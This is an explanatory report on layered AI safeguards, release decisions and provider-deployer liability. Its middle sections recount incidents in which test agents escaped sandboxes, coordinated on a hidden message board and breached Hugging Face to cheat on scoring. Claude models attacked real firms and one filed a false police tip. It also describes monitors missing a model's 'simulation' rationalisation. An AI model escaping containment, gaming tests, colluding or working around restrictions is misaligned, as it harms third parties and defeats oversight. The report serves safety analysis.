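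The system that monitors customers' tasks runs alongside the agent's work, so a harmful action can happen before the system intervenes. For some customers who connect their own software to Astra, it can raise an alert but can't link separate requests or pause the task.

No outside group approved the release as a whole. Apollo had three days, and the UK institute couldn't finish testing how Astra might evade monitors while working as an agent. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group reviewed a longer, confidential report on the safeguards before the company's leaders decided. OpenAI published the unfavorable results itself, and Gizmodo used them to argue that the system card was "not reassuring" about monitoring. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes someone, apparently inside the company, who was "deeply worried" about the trend. The release looks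 more like a deliberate trade between layers than false confidence, although the company could have misjudged the trade.

OpenAI says it won't accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well. It hasn't published the limit, so outsiders can't tell whether the next model has passed it.

### Signs of restraint

The Astra delay is evidence that companies do not treat safeguards as a formality. OpenAI stopped work that it could have continued, and Axios reported that this might be the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. OpenAI also voluntarily told the White House about its plans. However, it is unclear how much OpenAI gave up. The release came only 27 days after the August announcement, and OpenAI never said when it would otherwise have released Astra.

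Anthropic had also limited the release of Mythos Preview in April. Axios reports that the company called for a global pause in AI development in June, the month it released Fable 5. The call is weaker evidence of restraint than a delay, since a company that asks everyone to pause gives up little until its rivals agree.

Restraint of this kind is consistent with the theory of risk compensation. In Trammell's model, only a lab that is holding back models can respond to better safeguards by deploying more. Fable 5 fits that pattern, since Anthropic released it once its safeguards had improved. Whether such a release makes the public safer depends on how good the safeguards are, how dangerous the model is, and what rivals would have released in the meantime.

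Companies could make it easier to tell whether their release rules restrain releases or merely justify them by stating, before testing begins, which results would stop a release. For Fable 5, Anthropic could have said that it would wait if any expert team built a universal jailbreak in less than a set number of days, and that it would not release the model until the UK institute had spent that long trying. OpenAI could likewise publish its limit on monitoring before testing. After several releases, outsiders could see how often models failed and what the companies did next. The rules would be restraining releases if companies delayed the models that failed or released them in a more limited form, but merely justifying releases if companies kept changing the required result until each model passed.

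## Incidents at AI labs while some safeguards were switched off

When an AI lab runs a model internally, it may turn off several of the protections that the release documents describe for public use. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models running this way had broken into other companies' systems during tests. Both companies had relied on the test environment to contain the models, but it is harder to establish whether that reliance made anyone less careful.

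### What was on and what was off at OpenAI

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems, to find out how capable its models were and what safeguards they would need. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

OpenAI says in its technical report that it turned off the classifiers that block hacking so the results would reflect the models' true abilities. It also left out Codex's instructions to stay within bounds and the AI reviewer that checks risky actions. The monitors that read a model's reasoning weren't running during these tests either. The remaining safeguards were ordinary network security alerts and a sandbox with no direct internet access, which OpenAI had tested beforehand.

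The agents could still reach a shared service that supplied software packages. They found previously unknown flaws in it, used it to leave messages for one another, and got onto the internet. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep all of them apart. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test would be scored so that they could cheat. They took control of some of Hugging Face's servers and copied private data.

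OpenAI's staff had several warnings before they understood what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the board |
| June 27 | An alert about agents scanning the internal network | They traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue |
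| July 5 | An outage, and signs that agents had taken control of the package service | They fixed the flaws they knew about and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual use of internal credentials | They stopped the test and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11, eight days before the last alert. Even that alert came from the agents' activity inside OpenAI's network, not from the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that by then Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it.

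The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that when Hugging Face's defenders tried to analyze the attack with leading AI models, the models' safety filters blocked them, so they had to use a model they could run themselves. The attacking agents had no such filters.

### Trust in the sandbox and other explanations

OpenAI turned off the classifiers because the test measured whether the model could solve hacking problems, and the model had to be free to attempt them. A monitor that only read the model's reasoning and alerted staff wouldn't have prevented those attempts. But according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitors on training runs and on employees' use of its best models, which it considered the riskiest work. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning on tests like these.

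Surprise is a good explanation for what happened in May. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization, and the agents used previously unknown flaws. But by July 7, staff knew that agents had taken over the package service, and one team had seen them reach the internet in late May. Some of the surprise came from a failure to pass on what people in the company already knew. OpenAI admits that it should have responded sooner, but it hasn't explained why the team's observation went no further.

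OpenAI also says it needs strong isolation to do research safely without its product safeguards, which is direct evidence that it relied on the sandbox. It accepted the absence of some layers because another was in place. This was a deliberate form of risk compensation, and it would have been reasonable if the sandbox had worked.

The stronger claim, that trust in the sandbox made staff less attentive, has much less support. The staff on call may have let the test continue on June 27 because they trusted the sandbox, or because they thought scanning a network was normal behavior in a hacking test. OpenAI gives no reason for the decision.

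### Claude in three companies' systems

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organizations. The earliest of the six was in April. Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting the review, and the two organizations it could reach hadn't noticed anything.

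An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests. A misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic left the test machines connected to the internet, although Claude had been told they weren't. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. A research model broke into a third organization's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

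As at OpenAI, the usual classifiers and monitoring were off so that Anthropic could measure what the models could do. Anthropic wrote that this is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained." A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the setup of the test environment.

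Both companies were falsely confident because they relied on a barrier that wasn't there. Checking every connection before the tests began could have exposed the mistake. Given the research on shirking, each company may have left this check to the other, but Anthropic described only a misunderstanding.

That spring, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and tightened the isolation of its own systems, so general complacency is a poor explanation. Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by outside partners. It watched some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it only reviewed a sample of the records afterward.

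Anthropic also failed to foresee how its models would behave. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misbehavior by the models. Since then, a longer investigation has led it to think the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The models' safety training was still in place during the tests and also failed to prevent the attacks.

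### The false police tip

A different kind of gap led to the false tip that Anthropic disclosed in October. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions forbade logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, Claude wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, though the page contained no description.

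The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Philadelphia police learned of it only on October 7, 81 days later, and called the delay unacceptable. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic also found a case in which Claude submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped. The company attributes most of the behavior in its October report to "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task.

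Lack of foresight is a better explanation for the false tip than trust in another safeguard. The task required real web pages, so nobody was counting on a sealed environment, and whoever wrote the instructions had tried to list what could go wrong. The long delay shows that monitoring didn't make up for what the instructions left out, but it doesn't show that anyone wrote looser instructions because they were relying on monitoring.

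### Fewer protections inside than outside

In *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026), GovAI researcher Alan Chan criticized AI companies for running models internally without the safeguards they apply to the public versions. Chan called this "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents" but didn't name any. He also doubted that companies' published safety evaluations represent the settings in which they use their models.

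The companies' own findings support much of this criticism. OpenAI found that its product's instructions and software setup can make models over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside the task. Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked its three main incidents. Outsiders can therefore learn little from long, successful attacks on a model's public safeguards, like those in the system cards, about the risk from the same model in a test without those safeguards.

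Even so, the product safeguards might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. A hundredfold reduction would have left about seven of the 700 agents that took part, and a single agent found the 14 user credentials and shared them with the others. When a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once, a small rate of misbehavior can still cause an incident.

### Pauses and new monitors

Both companies slowed down afterward. Besides the pauses in training described earlier, OpenAI shut down the research model. It now monitors all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

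Anthropic stopped its hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It built a classifier that ends a test when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, and it asked its partners to run hacking tests offline by default. After the website incidents, it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had previously seen no immediate need to pause as long as its guardrails were followed. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner called OpenAI's pause a positive sign. She argued that what matters is whether companies give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not how long a particular delay lasts.

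### Whether more layers solve the problem

Adding layers addresses part of the problem, because the agents in these incidents had fewer protections than customers' agents do. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved those monitors with the incident in mind, so that claim doesn't show how well they would detect something new.

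An earlier alert also helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's staff received alerts 14 days and six days before the break-in. Anthropic had a similar problem in training, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed tasks as false alarms. The 30-minute rule may matter more than the extra monitors because it makes stopping the default when staff are unsure.

New layers can share a weakness with the old ones. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that it was in a simulation. A monitor that depends on the model's account of its situation can fail when that account is wrong. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior. OpenAI is separating its network controls so that one compromised service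 can't open a path to the internet.

The new layers have not ended the escapes. Gioino reports that OpenAI disclosed another one in September and paused training again. The protections were still inadequate, but the escape doesn't show that adding layers had made anyone careless.

Anthropic plans to keep live internet access off until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. Turning access back on would again mean relaxing one layer because of another. Whether that repeats the earlier mistake depends on how Anthropic tests the monitoring first. In July it relied on a closed environment that nobody had properly checked. It would have a much better reason to restore access if the monitor had caught planted violations in many kinds of task, including ones its designers hadn't seen.

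### Limits of incident reports

None of these reports has a comparison group, such as staff who received the same warnings but trusted the sandbox less. The replays with safeguards switched on compare only the models' behavior.

Uneventful tests also rarely become public. Anthropic's first review is a partial exception because it gives a total, with six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. But that review missed some records, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. These figures help show how rare the break-ins were, but not how often staff ignored a warning and nothing happened, which readers would need to know to judge whether the decision on June 27 was unusual.

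The companies also control much of the evidence. METR took no payment for its investigation and had access to more than a thousand full records of agents' work. But OpenAI chose which dates METR could examine and could remove confidential information from METR's report. The investigation did not cover the agents' earlier activity in training, OpenAI's response, or its planned remedies. METR could therefore explain much about why the agents cooperated, but not why OpenAI's staff let the test continue.

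Future incidents of this kind might not become public. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, cites the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require companies to report only certain serious events that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing," and the Hugging Face attack began in a structured test.

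## Laws and contracts dividing responsibility between AI providers and deployers

OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own models in the July incidents, but most AI products involve at least two companies. A provider builds the model and a deployer puts it into a product, so each can leave a safety check to the other. Laws and contracts help determine which company must do the check and which must pay if neither does it.

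### A bank's chatbot

Suppose a bank builds a customer chatbot on another company's model. The bank writes the chatbot's instructions, connects it to documents about fees and accounts, and decides whether it can take actions such as moving money. The provider trains the model, runs safety classifiers and looks for misuse across all its customers.

| Safeguard | Who can see how it works | Who can test it | Who can fix it | A mistaken assumption |
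|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Provider | Provider, and the bank from outside | Provider | The bank thinks the model will refuse to give bad financial advice |
| Provider's classifiers | Provider | Provider, and the bank from outside | Provider | The bank thinks they also catch fraud |
| Instructions and documents | Bank | Bank | Bank | The provider thinks the bank tested them with the current model |
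| Limits on account actions | Bank | Bank | Bank | The provider thinks customers must approve each payment |
| Monitoring | Each company sees its own part | Each tests its own part | Each fixes its own part | Each thinks the other is watching |

If the bank's chatbot tells a customer that the bank will refund a fee, and the bank's policy is not to, a classifier that looks for weapons and hacking wouldn't flag the error. Because safety depends on more than the model, the cause could be an outdated document, a vague instruction or a weakness in the model itself, and neither the bank nor the AI provider can examine all three.

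Privacy requirements can widen gaps in monitoring. A bank may ask the AI provider not to store its customers' conversations, which protects the customers but prevents the provider from searching old conversations for misuse. Unless the bank searches them itself, the product has one fewer layer of safeguards than either company may think.

### The comparison with cloud computing

Cloud companies faced a similar problem earlier, and they publish a "shared responsibility model" listing the security tasks that customers are responsible for. Amazon Web Services, for example, secures its buildings, hardware and the software that separates customers from one another, while customers secure their own data, passwords and settings.

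A clear division of responsibility doesn't guarantee that everyone does their part. In 2019 an intruder used a badly configured firewall to reach Capital One's data on Amazon's cloud and copied information about roughly 106 million people. A US bank regulator later fined Capital One $80 million. The clear division did, however, let investigators tell which company was responsible for the firewall.

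Responsibility is harder to divide for a chatbot, because a single wrong answer can depend on both the provider's model and the bank's instructions. An update to the model can also change how the chatbot follows instructions the bank tested months earlier. A useful agreement would therefore have to cover the model and instructions together, for example by requiring the provider to announce updates and the bank to repeat its tests after each one.

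### Responsibility along the supply chain

In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can't see who else contributed to a system. The bank knows which company provides its model but may know nothing about that company's suppliers.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a business that uses an AI system may not know the system's risks. A supplier may know about a risk but keep it confidential, or may not realize it has created one. A risk may also come from how several companies' technologies interact, in which case nobody can observe it until the system is in use.

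David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023). Many didn't think it was their job to answer the questions in responsible AI guidelines, and some believed the work belonged to the previous or next person in the chain. This is the best direct evidence that people in AI development leave safety work to others, though it shows only what engineers believed, not whether their products were less safe as a result. Nobody knows how common such gaps in responsibility are, partly because researchers have documented relatively little about the relationships between the companies involved, as *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) points out.

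### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

A badly placed rule can reduce safety even when each company knows exactly what the other is doing. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a provider that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. In the bank example, the bank is the specialist. The game has five steps:

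1. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the provider's model, the specialist's finished product, or both.
2. The two companies agree on how to split the revenue.
3. The provider builds a model with some level of safety and performance.
4. The specialist decides whether to go ahead, and how much to improve the model.
5. The companies share the revenue, which is higher for a better product.

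The simplest version of the model leaves out performance. Let *g* be the safety of the provider's model and *b* the safety of the finished product. If the companies split the revenue equally, their payoffs are:

- provider: ½*b* − *g*²
- specialist: ½*b* − (*b* − *g*)²

Each company gets half of the revenue and pays for the safety it adds. Each extra unit of safety costs more than the one before. With no regulation, each company adds 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.50.

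Now suppose the regulator requires a safety level of at least 0.40 from the specialist and nothing from the provider. The product already exceeds that level, but the specialist must now reach 0.40 even if the provider adds nothing. Reaching it alone costs the specialist 0.16 and earns it 0.20, so it stays in business. The provider can predict this and stops spending on safety. Its revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but it saves about 0.06 in costs and comes out ahead. The specialist has no reason to go beyond 0.40, so the product ends up less safe than it was without the rule.

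Without a rule, the provider wouldn't try this, because the specialist would add only 0.25 to an unsafe model and the provider would lose too much revenue.

| Minimum safety | Provider adds | Specialist adds | Product's safety | Provider's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Product 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Product 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
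| Model 0.50, product 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the companies split revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 for the specialist alone makes the product less safe, by as much as a quarter. In an example where the companies renegotiate the split after the rule appears, Laufer and colleagues find that safety drops less, from 0.50 to 0.49. They also prove that in this simple version there is always some weak rule on the specialist that backfires, as long as both companies get part of the revenue. The range of rules that backfire is wider when the provider keeps a larger share.

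A stricter rule on the specialist alone raises safety, but the specialist bears nearly all the cost. With a minimum of 0.60, the specialist makes no profit.

### When rules on both companies help

In the last row of the table, both companies earn more than they did without regulation, and the product is twice as safe. They could have agreed to this on their own, but neither could trust the other to keep the agreement. Each company pays the full cost of any safety it adds but gets only half of the resulting revenue, so each is tempted to do less than it promised unless a rule binds them both.

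For this to work, the rule has to require each company to do somewhat more than it would have done anyway. In the last row, each adds 0.25 more than before. With an equal split, both gain from any extra amount below 0.50, but beyond that the cost exceeds the added revenue.

These results depend on treating safety as a single quantity that either company can supply. But a bank can't make up for missing refusal training in someone else's model, and a provider can't check an answer against a refund policy it has never seen. If a rule requires something only the bank can do, such as checking its own documents, the provider has nothing to cut back in response. The results also depend on customers paying more for a safer product and the regulator measuring safety accurately. They are therefore best read as a warning about rules that hold a deployer to an overall safety standard and require nothing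 of its provider.

The provider in the model knows the specialist will do the work, so it isn't falsely confident. Its behavior is closer to social shirking, but between companies instead of colleagues. Nobody has yet tested whether real providers respond this way. A researcher could test this by checking whether AI models score worse on safety tests after a law puts new duties only on deployers.

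### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules for both providers and deployers, though some don't apply yet. Its definition of "provider" differs from everyday use and includes a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A bank that offers a chatbot under its own name would therefore usually be both its provider and its deployer, while the company that built the underlying model is the provider of a general-purpose model.

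| Role | Main duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, and tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do | August 2, 2025 |
| Provider of one of the most powerful models | Also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | August 2, 2025 |
| Provider of a chatbot | Make sure people know they are talking to an AI system | August 2, 2026 |
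| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, test and document the system, and design it so that people can oversee it | December 2, 2027 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, keep records and report problems | December 2, 2027 |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, which were due to take effect in August 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products will take effect on August 2, 2028. One reason for the delay was that European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. The standards bodies published the first of these in October 2026. The law firm Cobalt notes that the transparency duties kept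 their original date.

A bank's chatbot that only answers questions about fees isn't high-risk. But the EU AI Act treats AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). If the bank let its chatbot help decide who gets a loan, it would face much stricter duties from December 2027. This could happen even if the bank bought the chatbot ready-made, because a deployer takes on a provider's obligations if it puts someone else's system to a high-risk use (Mills, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, 2026).

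In that case the original provider normally has to provide information and technical access. However, it doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it clearly said that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in a contract can therefore leave the deployer with all the duties of a provider but much less knowledge of the system than the original provider has.

The AI Act mostly avoids the situation in which the Laufer model predicts harm, because its duties applied to model providers first. But only providers of the most powerful models have to reduce serious risks. Other providers mainly have to supply information, so a bank that builds on a smaller model is in a position more like that of the specialist in the Laufer model.

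The law also requires providers of high-risk systems to make it possible for the people overseeing those systems to stay aware of automation bias. This could help reduce complacency, but knowing about a weakness isn't always enough to guard against it, as Nilsson's cruise control experiment showed.

### What the contracts say

Contracts can shift costs between a provider and a deployer even where a law gives both duties. The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms and usage rules as of late 2025.

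| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks whether an answer is suitable? | The customer, with human review where appropriate | The customer, with human review where appropriate |
| What about decisions on credit? | No automated high-stakes decisions without human review | A qualified person must review the results when they directly affect consumers, and the customer must disclose the use of AI |
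| How much can the provider owe? | In most cases, up to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months | In most cases, up to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months |
| Does the provider defend the customer in court? | Yes, against certain copyright and other intellectual property claims | Yes, against certain copyright and other intellectual property claims |

The two contracts divide responsibility in nearly the same way. Both leave the customer to decide whether the model is good enough for the job. Both providers offer to defend customers against copyright claims, but not against claims over harmful advice. Anthropic's rules are more specific about what human review must involve, but the bank still has to do the review.

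OpenAI's terms also encourage customers to keep safeguards on, because the company's promise to defend them over a model's output doesn't apply if they disabled or ignored relevant filters or safety features. A similar condition for other kinds of harm would give deployers a financial reason to maintain each layer even when they trust the others.

Limits on liability can discourage repairs, a form of moral hazard between companies. Suppose the bank pays its provider $500,000 a year, and a flaw in the model leads the chatbot to give 40,000 customers wrong answers that cost them $50 each. If the bank compensates them, it loses $2 million and can recover at most $500,000, even if the provider was entirely at fault. A repair that cost $800,000 would be worthwhile for the two companies together, but not for a provider that considered only what it might owe this bank. It would become worthwhile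 to the provider if a second bank of the same size had the same problem. Providers with many customers or a reputation to protect therefore have more reason to fix a flaw than their liability under any single contract gives them.

### Three disputes over who is to blame

The contract between a provider and a deployer doesn't bind a customer who was harmed. In three well-known disputes, the company that the customer blamed said somebody or something else was responsible.

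In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about discounted fares after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly said that customers could apply for the discount after they traveled. When the airline refused to pay, Moffatt took it to a tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called a remarkable argument. The airline also said that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy.

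In 2024 a Canadian tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in the customer's favor and awarded about C$650 in damages. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had in effect relied on customers to catch the site's errors as a second layer of protection.

*No One to Blame* (2026) describes nine conditions under which it argues AI accountability cannot be achieved, including gaps between organizations. That claim is too strong if accountability only means that somebody has to pay. The tribunal held Air Canada liable without finding out why the chatbot made its mistake. But an award like this doesn't fix the underlying fault, and the tribunal didn't decide whether the airline could recover the money from whoever built the chatbot.

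In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley is suing the company that supplied the hiring software. He alleges that Workday's tools discriminated against him when he applied for jobs at many employers. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed the rejection of applicants over to its software. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that the court has since also allowed claims under California law.

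The case has not reached a final decision. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on November 10 Workday asked the court to stop applicants from suing as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the case. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge." It says each employer chooses which features to switch on and recruiters decide whom to reject. It also argues that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of those 15,000 people. Judge Lin is due to hear the arguments on March 9, 2027.

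Workday's defense would shift the blame to employers, who might in turn blame the software. But since October 1, 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). If Workday won its argument in a state with such a law, an applicant could still sue the employer.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the same company built the model and ran the product. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, and that no one intervened even though OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages about self-harm. If that is true, one layer detected the danger and no other layer acted on it, although OpenAI had no separate deployer to leave the work to.

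In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied responsibility and, with no deployer to blame, placed it on the user. It said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use by getting around its safeguards and using the service without a parent's permission. No court had ruled on these claims at that stage, and OpenAI has faced many more lawsuits since. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight lawsuits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in a single week of October 2026.

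None of these disputes shows that a company took less care because it expected someone else to pay. The companies made their arguments after the harm, when any defendant would try to blame someone else.

### Dividing duties or putting the provider first

Supporters of dividing duties argue that each company should be responsible for what it knows and controls. A bank that deploys a chatbot, for example, knows its customers, can test its own documents, and can stop the chatbot from moving money. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would keep the business that uses the system primarily responsible, but would give developers and other suppliers duties that match their contribution to the risk. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) asks governments to require developers, hosting companies, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. OpenAI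 has an interest in this arrangement because it would otherwise carry more of the burden.

The main argument for holding the provider primarily liable is that it can fix a flaw for every deployer at once. It also sees attacks on many customers and knows how it trained the model. A small deployer usually can't negotiate the contract, inspect the model or pay for expert testing. If a provider had to pay for harm its model caused, it would have a stronger reason to share what it knows.

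A provider can't supervise thousands of products it didn't design. If it were fully liable for them, it might block more harmless requests or refuse to serve banks and hospitals at all. Deployers might also take less care if someone else were liable for their mistakes. Laufer and colleagues warn that safety requirements for providers alone could give specialists a "free pass" to sell risky products.

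The disagreement is largely about which company can prevent a harm more cheaply, and the answer varies with the harm. The bank is better placed to prevent a wrong answer about its own refund policy, and the provider to prevent a jailbreak that works on every product built on its model. Duties are hardest to divide in advance when a failure depends on both companies, which is also when an injured customer is least able to find out who was at fault.

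The law can protect that customer by letting them claim the full amount from either company and leaving the two companies to divide the cost afterward. An EU directive on product liability, which member countries must put into national law by December 9, 2026, takes this approach. It treats software as a product, allows claims against the makers of defective components as well as finished products, and doesn't let a company use a contract to escape liability to an injured person. Both companies then have a reason to check the whole product, because either might have to pay for all of the harm. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help a customer whose only loss was a fee the bank refused to refund.
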